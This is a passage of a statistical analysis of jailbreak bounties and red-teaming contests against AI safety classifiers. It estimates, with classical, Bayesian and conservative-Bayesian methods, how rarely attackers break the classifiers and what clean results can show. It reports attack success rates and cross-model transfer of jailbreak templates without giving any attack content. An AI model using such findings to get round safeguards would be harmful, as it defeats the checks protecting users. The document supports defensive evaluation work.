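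Participants found 15 high-risk vulnerabilities in the last-generation system and the exchange classifier together, and the exchange classifier received 24.5 percent of the prompts. If the two systems were equally hard to break, each vulnerability would have a 24.5 percent chance of being found in the exchange classifier, so we would expect it to have about 3.7 of the 15. It had two, and the chance of two or fewer is about 25 percent, so luck could easily explain the difference.

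Cunningham and colleagues describe the exchange classifier as having 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt than the older system, and their published counts give a ratio of 2.1. With so few discoveries, that ratio is very uncertain. A 90 percent interval ranges from a discovery rate thirteen times lower than the older system's to one about 75 percent higher.

The same calculation for the production system gives a probability of about 15 percent. It received 22 percent of the prompts sent to it and the last-generation system. If it were no stronger than the last generation, we would expect about three of the 14 discoveries across both systems to be in it, and one was. If the production system and the two-stage system were equally strong, a split at least as favourable to the production system would occur about half the time.

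Pooling the three newer systems gives a clearer comparison with the last generation. Together they had eight discoveries in 993,000 prompts, against 13 in 695,000. If nothing had improved, a split this lopsided would occur about 4.5 percent of the time. This is moderate evidence that judging answers together with their prompts, which all three newer systems do, made jailbreaks harder to find. The evidence is weaker than that percentage suggests, because the systems were grouped after the results were known, Anthropic changed half the questions along the way, and some discoveries may have come from the same person.

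Kaur distinguishes bounding one system's failure rate from showing that one system is better than another, which takes far more trials. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 percent takes 299 trials with no failures. Detecting that a new system has halved a 1 percent failure rate takes about 3,700 trials on each system, and the test would still miss the improvement one time in five. At the last generation's rate of one discovery per 53,000 prompts, the same test would need about two million prompts on each system. The four systems in the 2026 paper received 1.7 million prompts in total.

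### What a clean result leaves open

The 1.6 percent bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and much lower rates fit the result better. If each participant had a 0.1 percent chance of winning, the chance that all 183 failed would be 83 percent. If each had a one-in-a-million chance, all 183 would almost certainly fail. A bounty this size can't distinguish between those two classifiers, though the difference matters greatly to a developer who expects thousands of attackers.

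Higher true rates could also produce a clean result, about half the time at 0.4 percent and 16 percent of the time at 1 percent. If six developers ran identical bounties on classifiers with a 1 percent failure rate, on average one of them would have no winner. If only that developer published its result, readers would see a perfect record for a system that one attacker in a hundred can break. The published zeros are therefore harder to interpret because OpenAI decided not to publish its results and Anthropic has not disclosed the count from its standing programme.

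The 95 percent confidence describes the method of calculating the bound. An analyst who used this method on many systems would set the bound too low at most one time in twenty. The bound alone does not establish a 95 percent probability that this particular classifier's failure rate is below 1.6 percent. That claim also requires a prior, an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test.

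Combining several bounds adds a further distortion. Suppose a developer tests two safeguards separately, 300 times each, and neither fails. Each failure rate then has an upper bound of 1 percent. If the safeguards fail independently, multiplying the bounds gives an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the chance that an attack gets past both. But for both rates to be as high as 1 percent, the developer would have needed an unlikely run of luck in both tests. Treating the 600 clean trials together gives a bound of about one in 40,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three for this, because the pessimism grows beyond the stated 5 percent with each probability the analyst combines. If the safeguards share a weakness, though, the extra pessimism may be too small to offset the higher chance that one attack gets past both.

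### Graders that miss successes

These bounds assume that the count of successes is correct. If the grader recognises only a fraction s of the genuine successes, the chance that a participant has a recorded success is s × p, and the test bounds s × p. Dividing that bound by s gives the bound on p, which is about 3/(n × s) after zero recorded successes.

If the grader caught 80 percent of genuine universal jailbreaks, the invited bounty's upper bound would rise from 1.6 to 2.0 percent. If it caught half, the bound would rise to 3.2 percent. Catch rates this low are plausible because a participant had to pass on every question. For example, a grader that accepts each good answer 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would accept ten good answers in a row only 60 percent of the time, which would raise the bound to 2.7 percent. Letting participants resubmit answers, as Anthropic's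 open challenge did, would recover most of the missed jailbreaks.

The correction also covers successes that never reach a grader. If a participant finds a universal jailbreak and does not report it, the developer records a failed attempt. If one in three successful participants did this, s would be at most two thirds.

Errors in the other direction matter less, because a lenient grader that sometimes passes useless answers cannot make a clean result look better than it is. But a single false pass matters when the count is one, as it was for Anthropic's production system, which had exactly one high-risk vulnerability. If the answers it produced met the grading criteria without being useful, the true count would be zero and the upper bound would fall from 0.024 to 0.015 per thousand prompts.

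### From 183 participants to a thousand attackers

Suppose a developer expects 1,000 people to attack the system after release, each as able and persistent as the bounty participants, and wants the chance that any of them succeeds to be no more than 5 percent. The probability that all 1,000 fail, (1 − p)^1000, must then be at least 0.95. This means that p, each attacker's probability of success, can be at most about 0.005 percent, or one in 19,500.

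To show with 95 percent confidence that p is that low, the developer would need about 58,000 participants, none of whom succeed. The number is so large because the developer wants to be confident both that p is this low and that no future attacker will succeed. In general, the developer needs about 58 unsuccessful participants for every attacker it expects, so the 183 participants in 2024 were enough for three expected attackers.

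If the developer only wanted to rule out a better than even chance that at least one of the 1,000 succeeds, it would still need about 4,300 participants and no winner. If it kept the 5 percent target but allowed one winner in its test, it would need about 92,000 participants.

At 26 hours each, 58,000 participants would work about 1.5 million hours, more than 300 times the 4,720 hours in Anthropic's invited bounty. No plausible increase in the prize would attract that much work, and even if one did, the developer would learn only about attackers who resemble the participants.

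A single success allows a much clearer conclusion at this scale. On the production system, participants found one high-risk vulnerability in 1,736 hours. At that rate, 1,000 attackers working 26 hours each would find about fifteen. The true rate could be much lower, because the participants may have been lucky. But even at the 95 percent lower confidence bound on the rate, the 1,000 attackers would have a slightly better than even chance of finding at least one. However, a high-risk vulnerability is a less demanding standard than a universal jailbreak, and the calculation assumes that nobody patches the classifier during the attack.

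### The same limit in safety-critical software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long a flight program must be tested to show that it meets a common requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They treated each input to the program as a trial with a constant chance of failure, which leads to the same exponential formula as the hourly bound above. A program that just meets this requirement would fail on average once in ten billion hours. Testers would therefore expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure on one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

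Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that no feasible amount of testing can establish reliability at this level. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly describes the levels that can be claimed with scientific justification as "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini on the limits of what can be shown about software that must be extremely dependable. It also notes that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related control systems, recognises that such reliability is difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

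Safety classifiers have a much looser target than one failure in ten billion hours. The target for 1,000 attackers, one success in 19,500 campaigns of 26 hours, is about one success in 500,000 hours. Butler and Finelli call rates in this range "moderate reliability", and testing can in principle confirm them. Engineers can test many copies of flight software side by side, but a developer cannot copy its bounty participants, and each trial takes a person days of work.

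Butler and Finelli describe an exception. If a system rarely receives inputs in service but testers can run each one quickly, testing may be able to show that it meets even an extreme target. In their example, a system that gets one input a month and takes a tenth of a second per input to check would take 16 days to test. An automated attacker that could do the work of a human campaign in minutes would give a developer the same advantage. If it found no jailbreaks, that result would bound the success rate of people only if it were at least as good at finding jailbreaks as they are. Kaur considers the most important open question about these limits to be how well adaptive, automated attacks scale for very rare failures.

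Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers can save time by fixing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an experiment in which programmers removed faults from a program one by one. Six fixes cut the failure probability per input from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent. Extrapolating to the one-in-a-billion requirement, they estimated that the programmers would have to remove 23 faults in all. Because each fault is rarer than the one before, it takes longer to find, and they estimated that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

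Anthropic patches jailbreaks as participants report them, which creates a similar difficulty. Strictly, trials against the old version do not count towards a bound for the patched one. If participants find a vulnerability after 198,000 prompts and the developer fixes it, the new version starts with no trials, even if the developer is sure it has improved. The developer can argue that most of the classifier is unchanged and carry over some of the earlier evidence, but this depends on a judgement about the patch that the earlier unsuccessful prompts cannot justify. Butler and Finelli point out that the alternative is to leave the last fault in place and test that version.

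They also argued against relying on redundancy. Engineers had hoped to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output, so that one version's mistake would not matter. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs and fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than there would be if the versions failed independently.

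Testing can reveal a strong dependence between the failures of two components, but a weak one can stay hidden for a very long time. Butler and Finelli give the example of two software versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true joint rate were once in ten million hours, a thousand times worse, a century of testing would still probably produce no joint failures. Similarly, when a developer stacks two classifiers, a bounty with no successful jailbreaks bounds only the failure rate of the combined system. A developer who multiplies the classifiers' separate rates to claim a much lower figure would need evidence of independence that no bounty of realistic size can provide.

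## Bayesian estimates and how much the prior decides

A bounty with no winners would have been surprising if the failure rate were above the 95 percent bound. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how probable each failure rate is given that result. Bayes' theorem gives these probabilities, but the analyst has to start from a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the results. Multiplying the prior at each rate by the probability of the results at that rate, and rescaling so the total is one, gives the posterior, the distribution after the results. The prior strongly affects the posterior when a bounty has no winners, but would hardly matter if it had hundreds.

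### Updating on participants and on hours

The usual prior for a probability p is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1) for two numbers a and b that the analyst chooses. The chance of k winners among n participants is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is another beta distribution, with a + k and b + n − k in place of a and b. Its mean is

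(a + k) / (a + b + n).

The prior therefore works like an earlier bounty with a winners and b losers, which the analyst adds to the real one.

When effort is measured in hours, the analyst uses a gamma prior, which works like an earlier test with *a* successes in *b* hours. After *k* successes in *T* hours of actual testing, the posterior mean success rate is (*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *T*). *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) writes the same kind of estimate as an average of the prior rate and the observed rate, weighted by the prior's hours and the hours of actual testing.

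The weight given to the prior can change the estimate a great deal. Participants in Anthropic's invited bounty of 2024 worked about 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. An analyst whose prior was equivalent to seeing one success in 1,000 hours would then estimate one success per 5,720 hours. A colleague who started from the same rate with more confidence, equivalent to seeing ten successes in 10,000 hours, would estimate one per 1,472 hours.

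### Three priors that are meant to be neutral

Analysts without firm views often use a default prior. The oldest is Laplace's uniform prior, with a = b = 1, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes it as a common approach in safety applications and calls the prior's mean of one half generally conservative. With no winners among 183 active participants, the posterior mean is 1/185, or 0.54 percent.

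Jeffreys' prior, with a = b = ½, puts more weight near 0 and 1. Statisticians like it because it gives consistent answers whether the analyst works with p, its logarithm or the odds. For zero out of 183, it gives an estimate of 0.5/184, or 0.27 percent, about half of Laplace's figure.

A third option, the log-uniform prior, gives every order of magnitude the same probability. It needs a lowest value above zero, because a total probability of 1 cannot be split equally among infinitely many orders of magnitude. If that value is one in a million, the range from one in a million to one in 100,000 and the range from 10 to 100 percent each get a sixth of the probability. The posterior mean is then 0.07 percent.

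The posterior also gives the chance that every participant in a later programme fails. Under the uniform prior, this chance is 184/(184 + m) for m new participants, which is almost exactly one half for a second bounty of 183 people. The table gives this chance under the other priors, and for the 1,000 attackers a developer might expect after release.

| Prior | Mean failure probability per participant | 95 percent upper limit | Chance of a winner among 183 more | Chance of a winner among 1,000 |
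|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.54 percent | 1.6 percent | 50 percent | 84 percent |
| Jeffreys | 0.27 percent | 1.0 percent | 29 percent | 61 percent |
| Log-uniform, from one in a million | 0.07 percent | 0.36 percent | 9 percent | 23 percent |

The uniform (Laplace) prior gives the same upper limit as the rule of three, to the precision shown. So a reader who takes the 1.6 percent bound to mean "95 percent probable that the rate is lower" is in effect assuming that prior.

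A single success brings the estimates from the three priors much closer together. Testers of the production-grade system that Cunningham and colleagues described found one high-risk vulnerability in about 1,736 hours. The hourly versions of the priors give mean rates of one vulnerability per 868, 1,157 and 1,736 hours. The highest estimate is twice the lowest, compared with eight times after the clean bounty.

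### The probability that no jailbreak exists

All three priors rule out a failure probability of exactly zero. Yet a classifier might have no jailbreak that attackers of a given skill could find in a given time. Reliability engineers have studied the same possibility in software. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues define perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment, and ask how failure-free operation should change its probability. They restrict the question to systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect".

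To allow for this, an analyst can put a lump of probability on "no findable jailbreak" and spread the rest over positive values of p. Suppose the lump is 10 percent. If there is no findable jailbreak, a clean bounty is certain. If there is one, the chance of a clean bounty is (1 − p)^183, averaged over the prior for p. Under the uniform prior, this average is 1/184, or 0.54 percent, so the lump grows to

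0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0054) ≈ 95 percent.

Under the log-uniform prior, the average is 58 percent, and the same lump grows only to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.58) ≈ 16 percent.

With Jeffreys' prior it reaches 73 percent. The evidence is the same in all three cases, 183 people who failed.

The uniform prior gives such a high figure because it predicts the result so poorly. Under that prior, the expected number of winners is about 91, half of the participants, and nobody won. This nearly rules out the hypothesis that a jailbreak exists *with p spread uniformly*, and almost all the probability that this hypothesis loses goes to the lump. Under the log-uniform prior, a bounty with no winners was more likely than not, so the result is only weak evidence against it.

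Adding the lump thus changes the uniform prior from the most pessimistic of the three to the most optimistic. Without a lump, it gives an 84 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 similar attackers succeeds. With a 10 percent lump, it gives 4 percent, compared with 19 percent under the log-uniform prior.

*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) shows that a single counterexample reduces the probability of a "never fails" hypothesis to zero, however many successes came before it. If the 184th participant had found a universal jailbreak, the lump's 95 percent probability would have fallen to zero, unless the analyst had allowed for grader error.

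### Why the orders of magnitude are the better spread

The uniform prior gives a 90 percent probability that more than one participant in ten can break the classifier, and a 99 percent probability that more than one in a hundred can. Hardly anyone who has followed these programmes believes failure is that likely. Even in Anthropic's open challenge, only about 1 percent of the counted participants cleared every question. The uniform prior looks neutral only because it spreads probability evenly over p, which leaves almost none for small values of p.

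There is also a positive reason to expect failure rates to vary by orders of magnitude. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a program as having faults of very different sizes, with testers finding the largest first, roughly speaking. It cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli's debugging data fit the same pattern, and jailbreaks probably do too. If a jailbreak needs an unusual cipher, a particular role-play and a certain way of splitting the question, its probability is the product of three probabilities, and a product of several uncertain factors can easily range over several orders of magnitude.

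The result under the log-uniform prior also depends on the lowest value chosen for its range. If the range starts at one in a billion instead of one in a million, the 10 percent lump grows to 13 percent instead of 16, and if it starts at one in 10,000, the lump grows to 23 percent. An analyst should report this variation, but it is small compared with the gap between 16 and 95 percent. The exact lowest value also matters little in practice. With a failure probability of one in a million, 1,000 attackers have a 0.1 percent chance of at least one success, so the risk for that year is nearly the same as if there were no jailbreak to find.

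A prior can also give too little weight to small failure probabilities. *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events* (2016) gives an example in which the prior density falls exponentially fast as the event's probability approaches zero. If the event is rare, an observer with this prior needs a very large amount of data to accept that. Similarly, an analyst convinced that every classifier has a fairly easy jailbreak would need many bounties without a successful jailbreak to accept that a classifier's failure probability is low.

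### Where an informed prior can come from

Since the prior affects the estimate so much, the analyst should be able to justify it. One possible basis is how earlier defences fared. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest finding what fraction of similar systems that had passed similar checks turned out to have no safety faults after long use, then lowering that fraction to allow for doubts about the data.

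Attackers have broken many jailbreak defences after publication. In Anthropic's six tests with published counts, participants or outside experts found universal jailbreaks in four of the systems, counting answers at half detail. In the other two, the 2024 prototype and the 2026 production system, nobody had found one by the end of the test, apart from the report that exploited the deployment fault. So at most two of the six had no findable universal jailbreak. Even a prior probability of one third that a system has none rises only to 46 percent after a bounty in which 183 people fail to find one, if the rest of the prior is log-uniform. But six related systems from one company are a small sample, and the later ones may well be stronger.

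An earlier version of the same classifier is a closer comparison. Pooling the results for the last-generation and production systems, as if nothing had changed, gives one high-risk vulnerability per 64,000 prompts. Counting each old prompt as a tenth of a new one gives one per 116,000, and the new data alone give one per 198,000. Choosing the discount means judging how much the redesign changed, and the counts are too small to settle that. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system.

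The remaining source is expert judgement, but experts find it hard to state even one or two points of their distribution, according to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. They describe the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s. The safety case originally required the software that shuts the reactor down to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and a review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the back-up system could be relied on more. The regulators accepted that figure, and extensive testing later supported it. But Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody had said how confident the assessors were in either number.

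Experts' confidence can also be misplaced. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of badly wrong safety assessments.

A prior can misrepresent an expert's opinion even when its mean matches the expert's estimate. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) argues that choosing a beta distribution by its mean fails for rare events. If an expert expects about one attacker in 1,000 to succeed, the settings in the paper's example, a = 0.01 and b = 9.99, give the right mean but put about 90 percent of the probability below one in a million. The mean is much higher than that because the rest of the probability is spread over larger values. An expert who saw the whole curve would probably reject it. It is better to ask the expert for probabilities, such as how likely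 it is that fewer than one attacker in 100 would succeed, and that fewer than one in 10,000 would.

### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Conservative Bayesian inference, which reliability researchers at City, University of London have developed with colleagues elsewhere, does not require a complete prior. The assessor states only the beliefs that evidence supports. Among the priors that fit those beliefs, the method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

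Bishop and colleagues begin with an argument they had met in practice. An engineer is 99 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. To be safe, the engineer claims only one in 1,000 and treats that figure as certain. But the engineer's belief does not specify how the other 1 percent of probability is distributed. In the worst case, it all lies at p = 1, meaning the system always fails, and the chance of failure on the next demand is about 1 percent, ten times the engineer's figure. Bishop and colleagues call this worst-case reasoning "very unforgiving" until extensive failure-free operation supplements the beliefs.

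A bounty with no winners supplies some of that evidence. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent confident that at most one participant in 1,000 could break a classifier, and has no other belief about it. Before the bounty, the worst-case average failure probability is 10.1 percent, which assumes that the remaining 10 percent of belief is on a classifier that everyone can break. After 183 people have failed, that assumption no longer gives the worst case, because such a classifier would have had winners. The worst case now puts the 10 percent on a failure probability of about 0.65 percent, at which 183 people would still all fail about three times in ten. The worst-case average falls to 0.12 percent.

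Zhao, Salako and colleagues apply the method to a different question, how confident an assessor may be that the failure probability is below a bound B. The assessor has prior confidence θ that the system meets a stricter engineering goal ε. The worst prior has two points. It puts probability θ exactly at ε, and the rest just above B, where an unacceptable system has its best chance of passing the test. After n clean trials, the confidence in the bound is at least

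θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − B)^n].

The table applies this formula to bounties, with a goal of one success per 1,000 participants and a bound of one per 100.

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Confidence in the 1 percent bound after 183 clean participants | Clean participants needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 37 percent | 569 |
| 50 percent | 84 percent | 326 |
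| 90 percent | 98 percent | 83 |

The classical calculation requires 299 participants regardless of prior beliefs. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern for self-driving cars. To show with 95 percent confidence that the cars have no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality. The conservative Bayesian method requires 69 million if the assessor starts 90 percent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than people, and 476 million if the assessor starts 10 percent confident. Under the conservative method, fatality-free miles alone can never show that the cars are more than a hundred times safer, because the assessor's prior beliefs allow the fatality rate to be exactly at that level.

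The conservative method also reacts strongly to failures. After a single death, supporting one claim about fatality rates takes 243 million miles with the classical method and 3.9 billion with the conservative one, given the same 90 percent starting confidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports a comparable gap even without failures. With a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough to claim about 99 percent probability that the next 46 will also be failure-free. Using only a few points of that prior and the worst distribution that fits them raises the requirement to between 39,000 and 47,000 demands.

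Salako and Muhammad also cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that, after a failure has been fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to discard the record and restart the test. Under the uniform prior, one failure then raises the total requirement in their example from 4,602 demands to 9,229. For a developer who patches each reported jailbreak, the equivalent would be to keep counting the jailbreak after the patch.

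When a new version replaces the tested one, Zhao and colleagues let the assessor also state φ, their confidence that the new version is no worse. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, enough to support the claim about human drivers. To support the same claim, the new version needs another 19 million clean miles if φ is 99 percent and another 170 million if φ is 80 percent. In the bounty example with 50 percent prior confidence, lowering φ from 100 to 90 percent cuts the confidence in the 1 percent bound from 84 to 65 percent. A further 183 clean participants on the new version raise it to 91 percent.

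The method is conservative only for the quantity it is set up to assess. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst prior for one quantity, such as confidence in a bound, can be too optimistic for another, such as the average failure rate, and that no prior is the worst for every purpose. The quality of the records matters too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends the method to software that decides whether a car should intervene. Salako and Muhammad found that records which count failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

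### The evidential ceiling

Analysts with different priors can still agree on how much a result should change their beliefs. The likelihood ratio measures this change by dividing the probability of the result if the system is bad by its probability if the system is good. Multiplying the prior odds that the system is bad by this ratio gives the new odds. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can change belief within a fixed testing budget.

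For a clean result, Kaur compares a bad system, which fails at rate p, with a good one that fails at half that rate. After n independent trials the ratio is

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n ≈ e^(−np/2).

With the 520 prompts of the public test set AdvBench and a failure rate of one in 1,000 for the bad system, the likelihood ratio is 0.77. An analyst who thought the two systems equally likely would give the bad one a probability of 44 percent after a pass. If harm is a hundred times rarer, the ratio is above 0.99, because both systems will almost certainly pass. For any fixed number of trials, the ratio approaches 1 as harm gets rarer, and a ratio of 1 means the test provides no evidence.

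One harmful answer among the 520 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.54 at the same rates, so it is stronger evidence than the clean result. At higher rates, the clean result is stronger. Kaur finds that the two are equally strong when the bad rate is about 0.13 percent. For a bounty with 183 participants, the same formula gives 0.38 percent. In that bounty, one winner is stronger evidence than none for deciding between rates of 0.2 and 0.1 percent, but weaker for deciding between 1 and 0.5 percent. In the second case, one winner even counts slightly in the classifier's favour, because the worse system would probably have produced more winners.

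Kaur sets the threshold for the likelihood ratio at one divided by the product of the prior odds that the system is bad and the number of times worse it is to release a bad system than to delay a good one. If releasing a bad system is 100 times worse and the prior odds are even, the ratio has to fall to 0.01. Reaching that takes 915 clean trials when comparing failure rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent, and about 92,000 when comparing 0.01 percent and 0.005 percent. With 183 clean participants, the ratio for 1 percent against 0.5 percent is 0.40.

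Much of this depends on the assumption that the good classifier is exactly twice as good as the bad one, but a clean result is weak evidence even without it. If the good classifier is perfect and the bad one fails one time in 1,000, 183 clean participants multiply the odds of the bad one by only 0.83. The weight of a single success does depend on the assumption. In Kaur's comparison, one success can at most double the odds of the bad classifier, because the good one fails half as often. If the good classifier is a thousand times better, one success can raise those odds almost a thousandfold, and the crossing point for 183 participants moves from 0.38 to 1.9 percent. If the good classifier has no findable jailbreak, one genuine success rules it out.

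Kaur also replaces the two known rates with two fixed points, but an analyst usually has a range. Averaging over a range makes the likelihood ratio depend on the prior, which it avoids only when each hypothesis specifies a single rate. In the lump calculation, for example, the ratio of "a jailbreak exists" to "none exists" after a clean bounty was 0.005 with the uniform prior and 0.58 with the log-uniform one.

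The same formula covers any way of searching for failures. If q1 is the chance that one run of the search succeeds against a bad system, and q0 is the chance that it succeeds against a good one, then one clean run multiplies the odds that the system is bad by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0). If the search succeeds against 90 percent of bad systems and 10 percent of good ones, one clean run divides those odds by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to do the same at a harm rate of one in 1,000. If the search succeeds against 90 percent of bad systems and 85 percent of good ones, five clean runs reduce the odds by a factor of only 7.6. If both figures are 90 percent, a clean run gives no information about the system, and the same is true if the attackers make no effort and both figures are zero. A clean run is therefore strong evidence only if the search fails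 much more often against good systems than against bad ones.

Kaur says these percentages are illustrations, and nobody appears to have measured them for a jailbreak bounty. Kaur recommends measuring q1 on a reference system with a known weakness. Anthropic has unintentionally come close to this, because participants had already broken the last-generation system repeatedly. At that system's discovery rate, the prompts sent to the production system would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 97.5 percent chance of at least one. They produced one, which is about three times more probable if the production system's rate is half the old one than if the two rates are the same. This is modest evidence of improvement. The calculation treats the old rate as exact, though it is estimated from only 13 discoveries, and treats prompts as independent trials, though one attacker's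 prompts build on each other.

Kaur's work also implies that testers can learn more from the same effort by counting a more common event. Rescoring the recorded results cannot add information that the test did not collect, but a criterion that detects lesser failures raises the rate at which bad systems fail. Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, which gave them 21 events across four systems, compared with at most a handful of universal jailbreaks. The analyst then has to know how often a lesser failure leads to a universal jailbreak. In the last-generation system the proportion was about a third, but that estimate comes from very few cases.

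## Participant numbers, hours and skill

The bounds and estimates so far treat a bounty as a series of identical, independent trials. But participants learn from their failed prompts, borrow methods from each other, differ greatly in skill and give up at different times. Some of these departures barely change the bounds, but others mean that a low failure probability against the average participant is almost no evidence of how a classifier would perform against a determined expert.

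### Choosing the trial

If an expert sends a hundred probes, each based on the reply to the one before, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Kaur thinks testers are most likely to make their results look too good by counting the probes separately. A second trial requires someone to start again with nothing carried over. Under this rule, Anthropic's 2024 invited bounty supplied at most 183 trials, however many prompts the participants sent.

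On Crucible, a free site where the company Dreadnode hosts challenges for people who want to practise attacking language models, the success rate per attempt is far lower than the success rate per challenge. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Only 1.97 percent of the attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79 percent of the challenges they took on. The first figure alone would make these systems look robust, although a person who set out to break one had about an even chance of succeeding.

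*Gandalf the Red* (2025) studies a game in which players try to extract a password from a language model. Its unit of analysis is the session, which lasts until the player enters the right password or quits. At one level with a weak defence, players failed in 20 to 38 percent of sessions when the model was a general assistant, and in 34 to 81 percent when it had a narrower job. A developer who expects a certain number of attackers needs an attacker failure rate per session or per campaign.

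### How much correlated prompts are worth

Counting a campaign as a single trial is cautious, because a hundred prompts from one person do explore more than one prompt would. Statisticians measure how much more with the design effect. Suppose each person sends m prompts, and the outcomes of any two prompts from the same person have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the overall success rate is then larger than it would be for independent prompts by a factor of

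1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The 1 accounts for each prompt's own variation, and the rest of the factor comes from that prompt's correlation with the person's other m − 1 prompts. Dividing the total number of prompts by this factor gives the effective sample size.

In Anthropic's open challenge of February 2025, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats, or about 885 each. If ρ is 0.1, a value Kaur uses for illustration, the design effect is 89, and the 300,000 chats carry as much information as about 3,400 independent ones. If ρ is 0.01, they are equivalent to about 30,000 independent chats, and if it is 0.5, about 680. More chats from the same people would have added little information. As the number of chats per participant grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of participants divided by ρ, and with ρ at 0.1 the challenge had already reached 99 percent of that limit.

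The formula assumes that everyone sends the same number of prompts, which is never true. On Crucible the median user made 18 attempts, the mean was 128, and one user made 37,698, more than a sixth of the total. When users send different numbers of prompts, m has to be the average group size across prompts rather than across users, and this one user raises it from 128 to more than 6,600. If ρ is 0.1, the 214,271 attempts are then equivalent to about 320 independent attempts for estimating the overall success rate, compared with 15,600 if the analyst uses the plain average.

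Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size directly into the rule of three, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, while a bound after zero successes depends on the probability of seeing none. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each person has their own success rate and these rates follow a beta distribution. If nobody had finished the open challenge, treating the chats as independent would give an upper bound of one success per 100,000 chats. The effective sample size would give one per 1,100, and the beta-binomial model with the same ρ would give one per 4,700. The bound per participant would be 0.9 percent in every case, because it does not depend on how similar one person's chats are.

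That last bound still assumes that participants are independent, but attack methods spread. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents, systems that act through software tools, break their operators' rules. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, especially those from the same developer, and one template worked for 58 percent of the forbidden behaviours on one Google model. If participants in a bounty share what they know, they tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation between people of only 0.02, the 183 participants of 2024 would be equivalent to about 39 independent ones, and the beta-binomial bound on their average success rate would rise from 1.6 to 3.9 percent.

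Clustering also weakens comparisons between systems. The three newer systems tested by Cunningham and colleagues did better than the last generation. The probability that luck alone would produce a lead this large is 4.5 percent if discoveries are independent, but about 12 percent if they tend to come in pairs because the same person finds two variants of a method.

### Skill

Suppose that 1 percent of the people who might join a bounty would break the classifier half the time, and the other 99 percent never would. A randomly chosen participant then has a 0.5 percent chance of success, and a bounty with 183 such participants has a 40 percent chance of ending without a winner. In two out of five bounties without a winner, none of the capable people took part. A team from the capable 1 percent would still break the classifier half the time.

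The 1.6 percent bound from the rule of three is correct, since the true average is 0.5 percent. It also holds for future attackers from the same pool. Among 1,000 of them, about ten would be capable, and the chance of at least one success would be 99 percent, which matches the prediction from the average rate. The bound does not apply to one particular attacker, or to a group with a higher share of capable people than the bounty had.

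A bounty with no successes limits only the product of two numbers, the share of capable people and the rate at which they succeed. A product of 1.6 percent could mean that everyone has a 1.6 percent chance, that one person in 31 succeeds half the time, or that one in 62 always succeeds. The 183 failures are not enough to tell these cases apart, but the last would alarm a developer worried about professional attackers.

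Testing capable people directly takes far fewer participants. To show with 95 percent confidence that the capable 1 percent succeed less than half the time, a developer would need 598 unsuccessful participants from the general pool, or five unsuccessful participants known to belong to the 1 percent. Identifying these people is difficult. A record of breaking an earlier classifier is probably the best guide, though it shows skill against the old defence.

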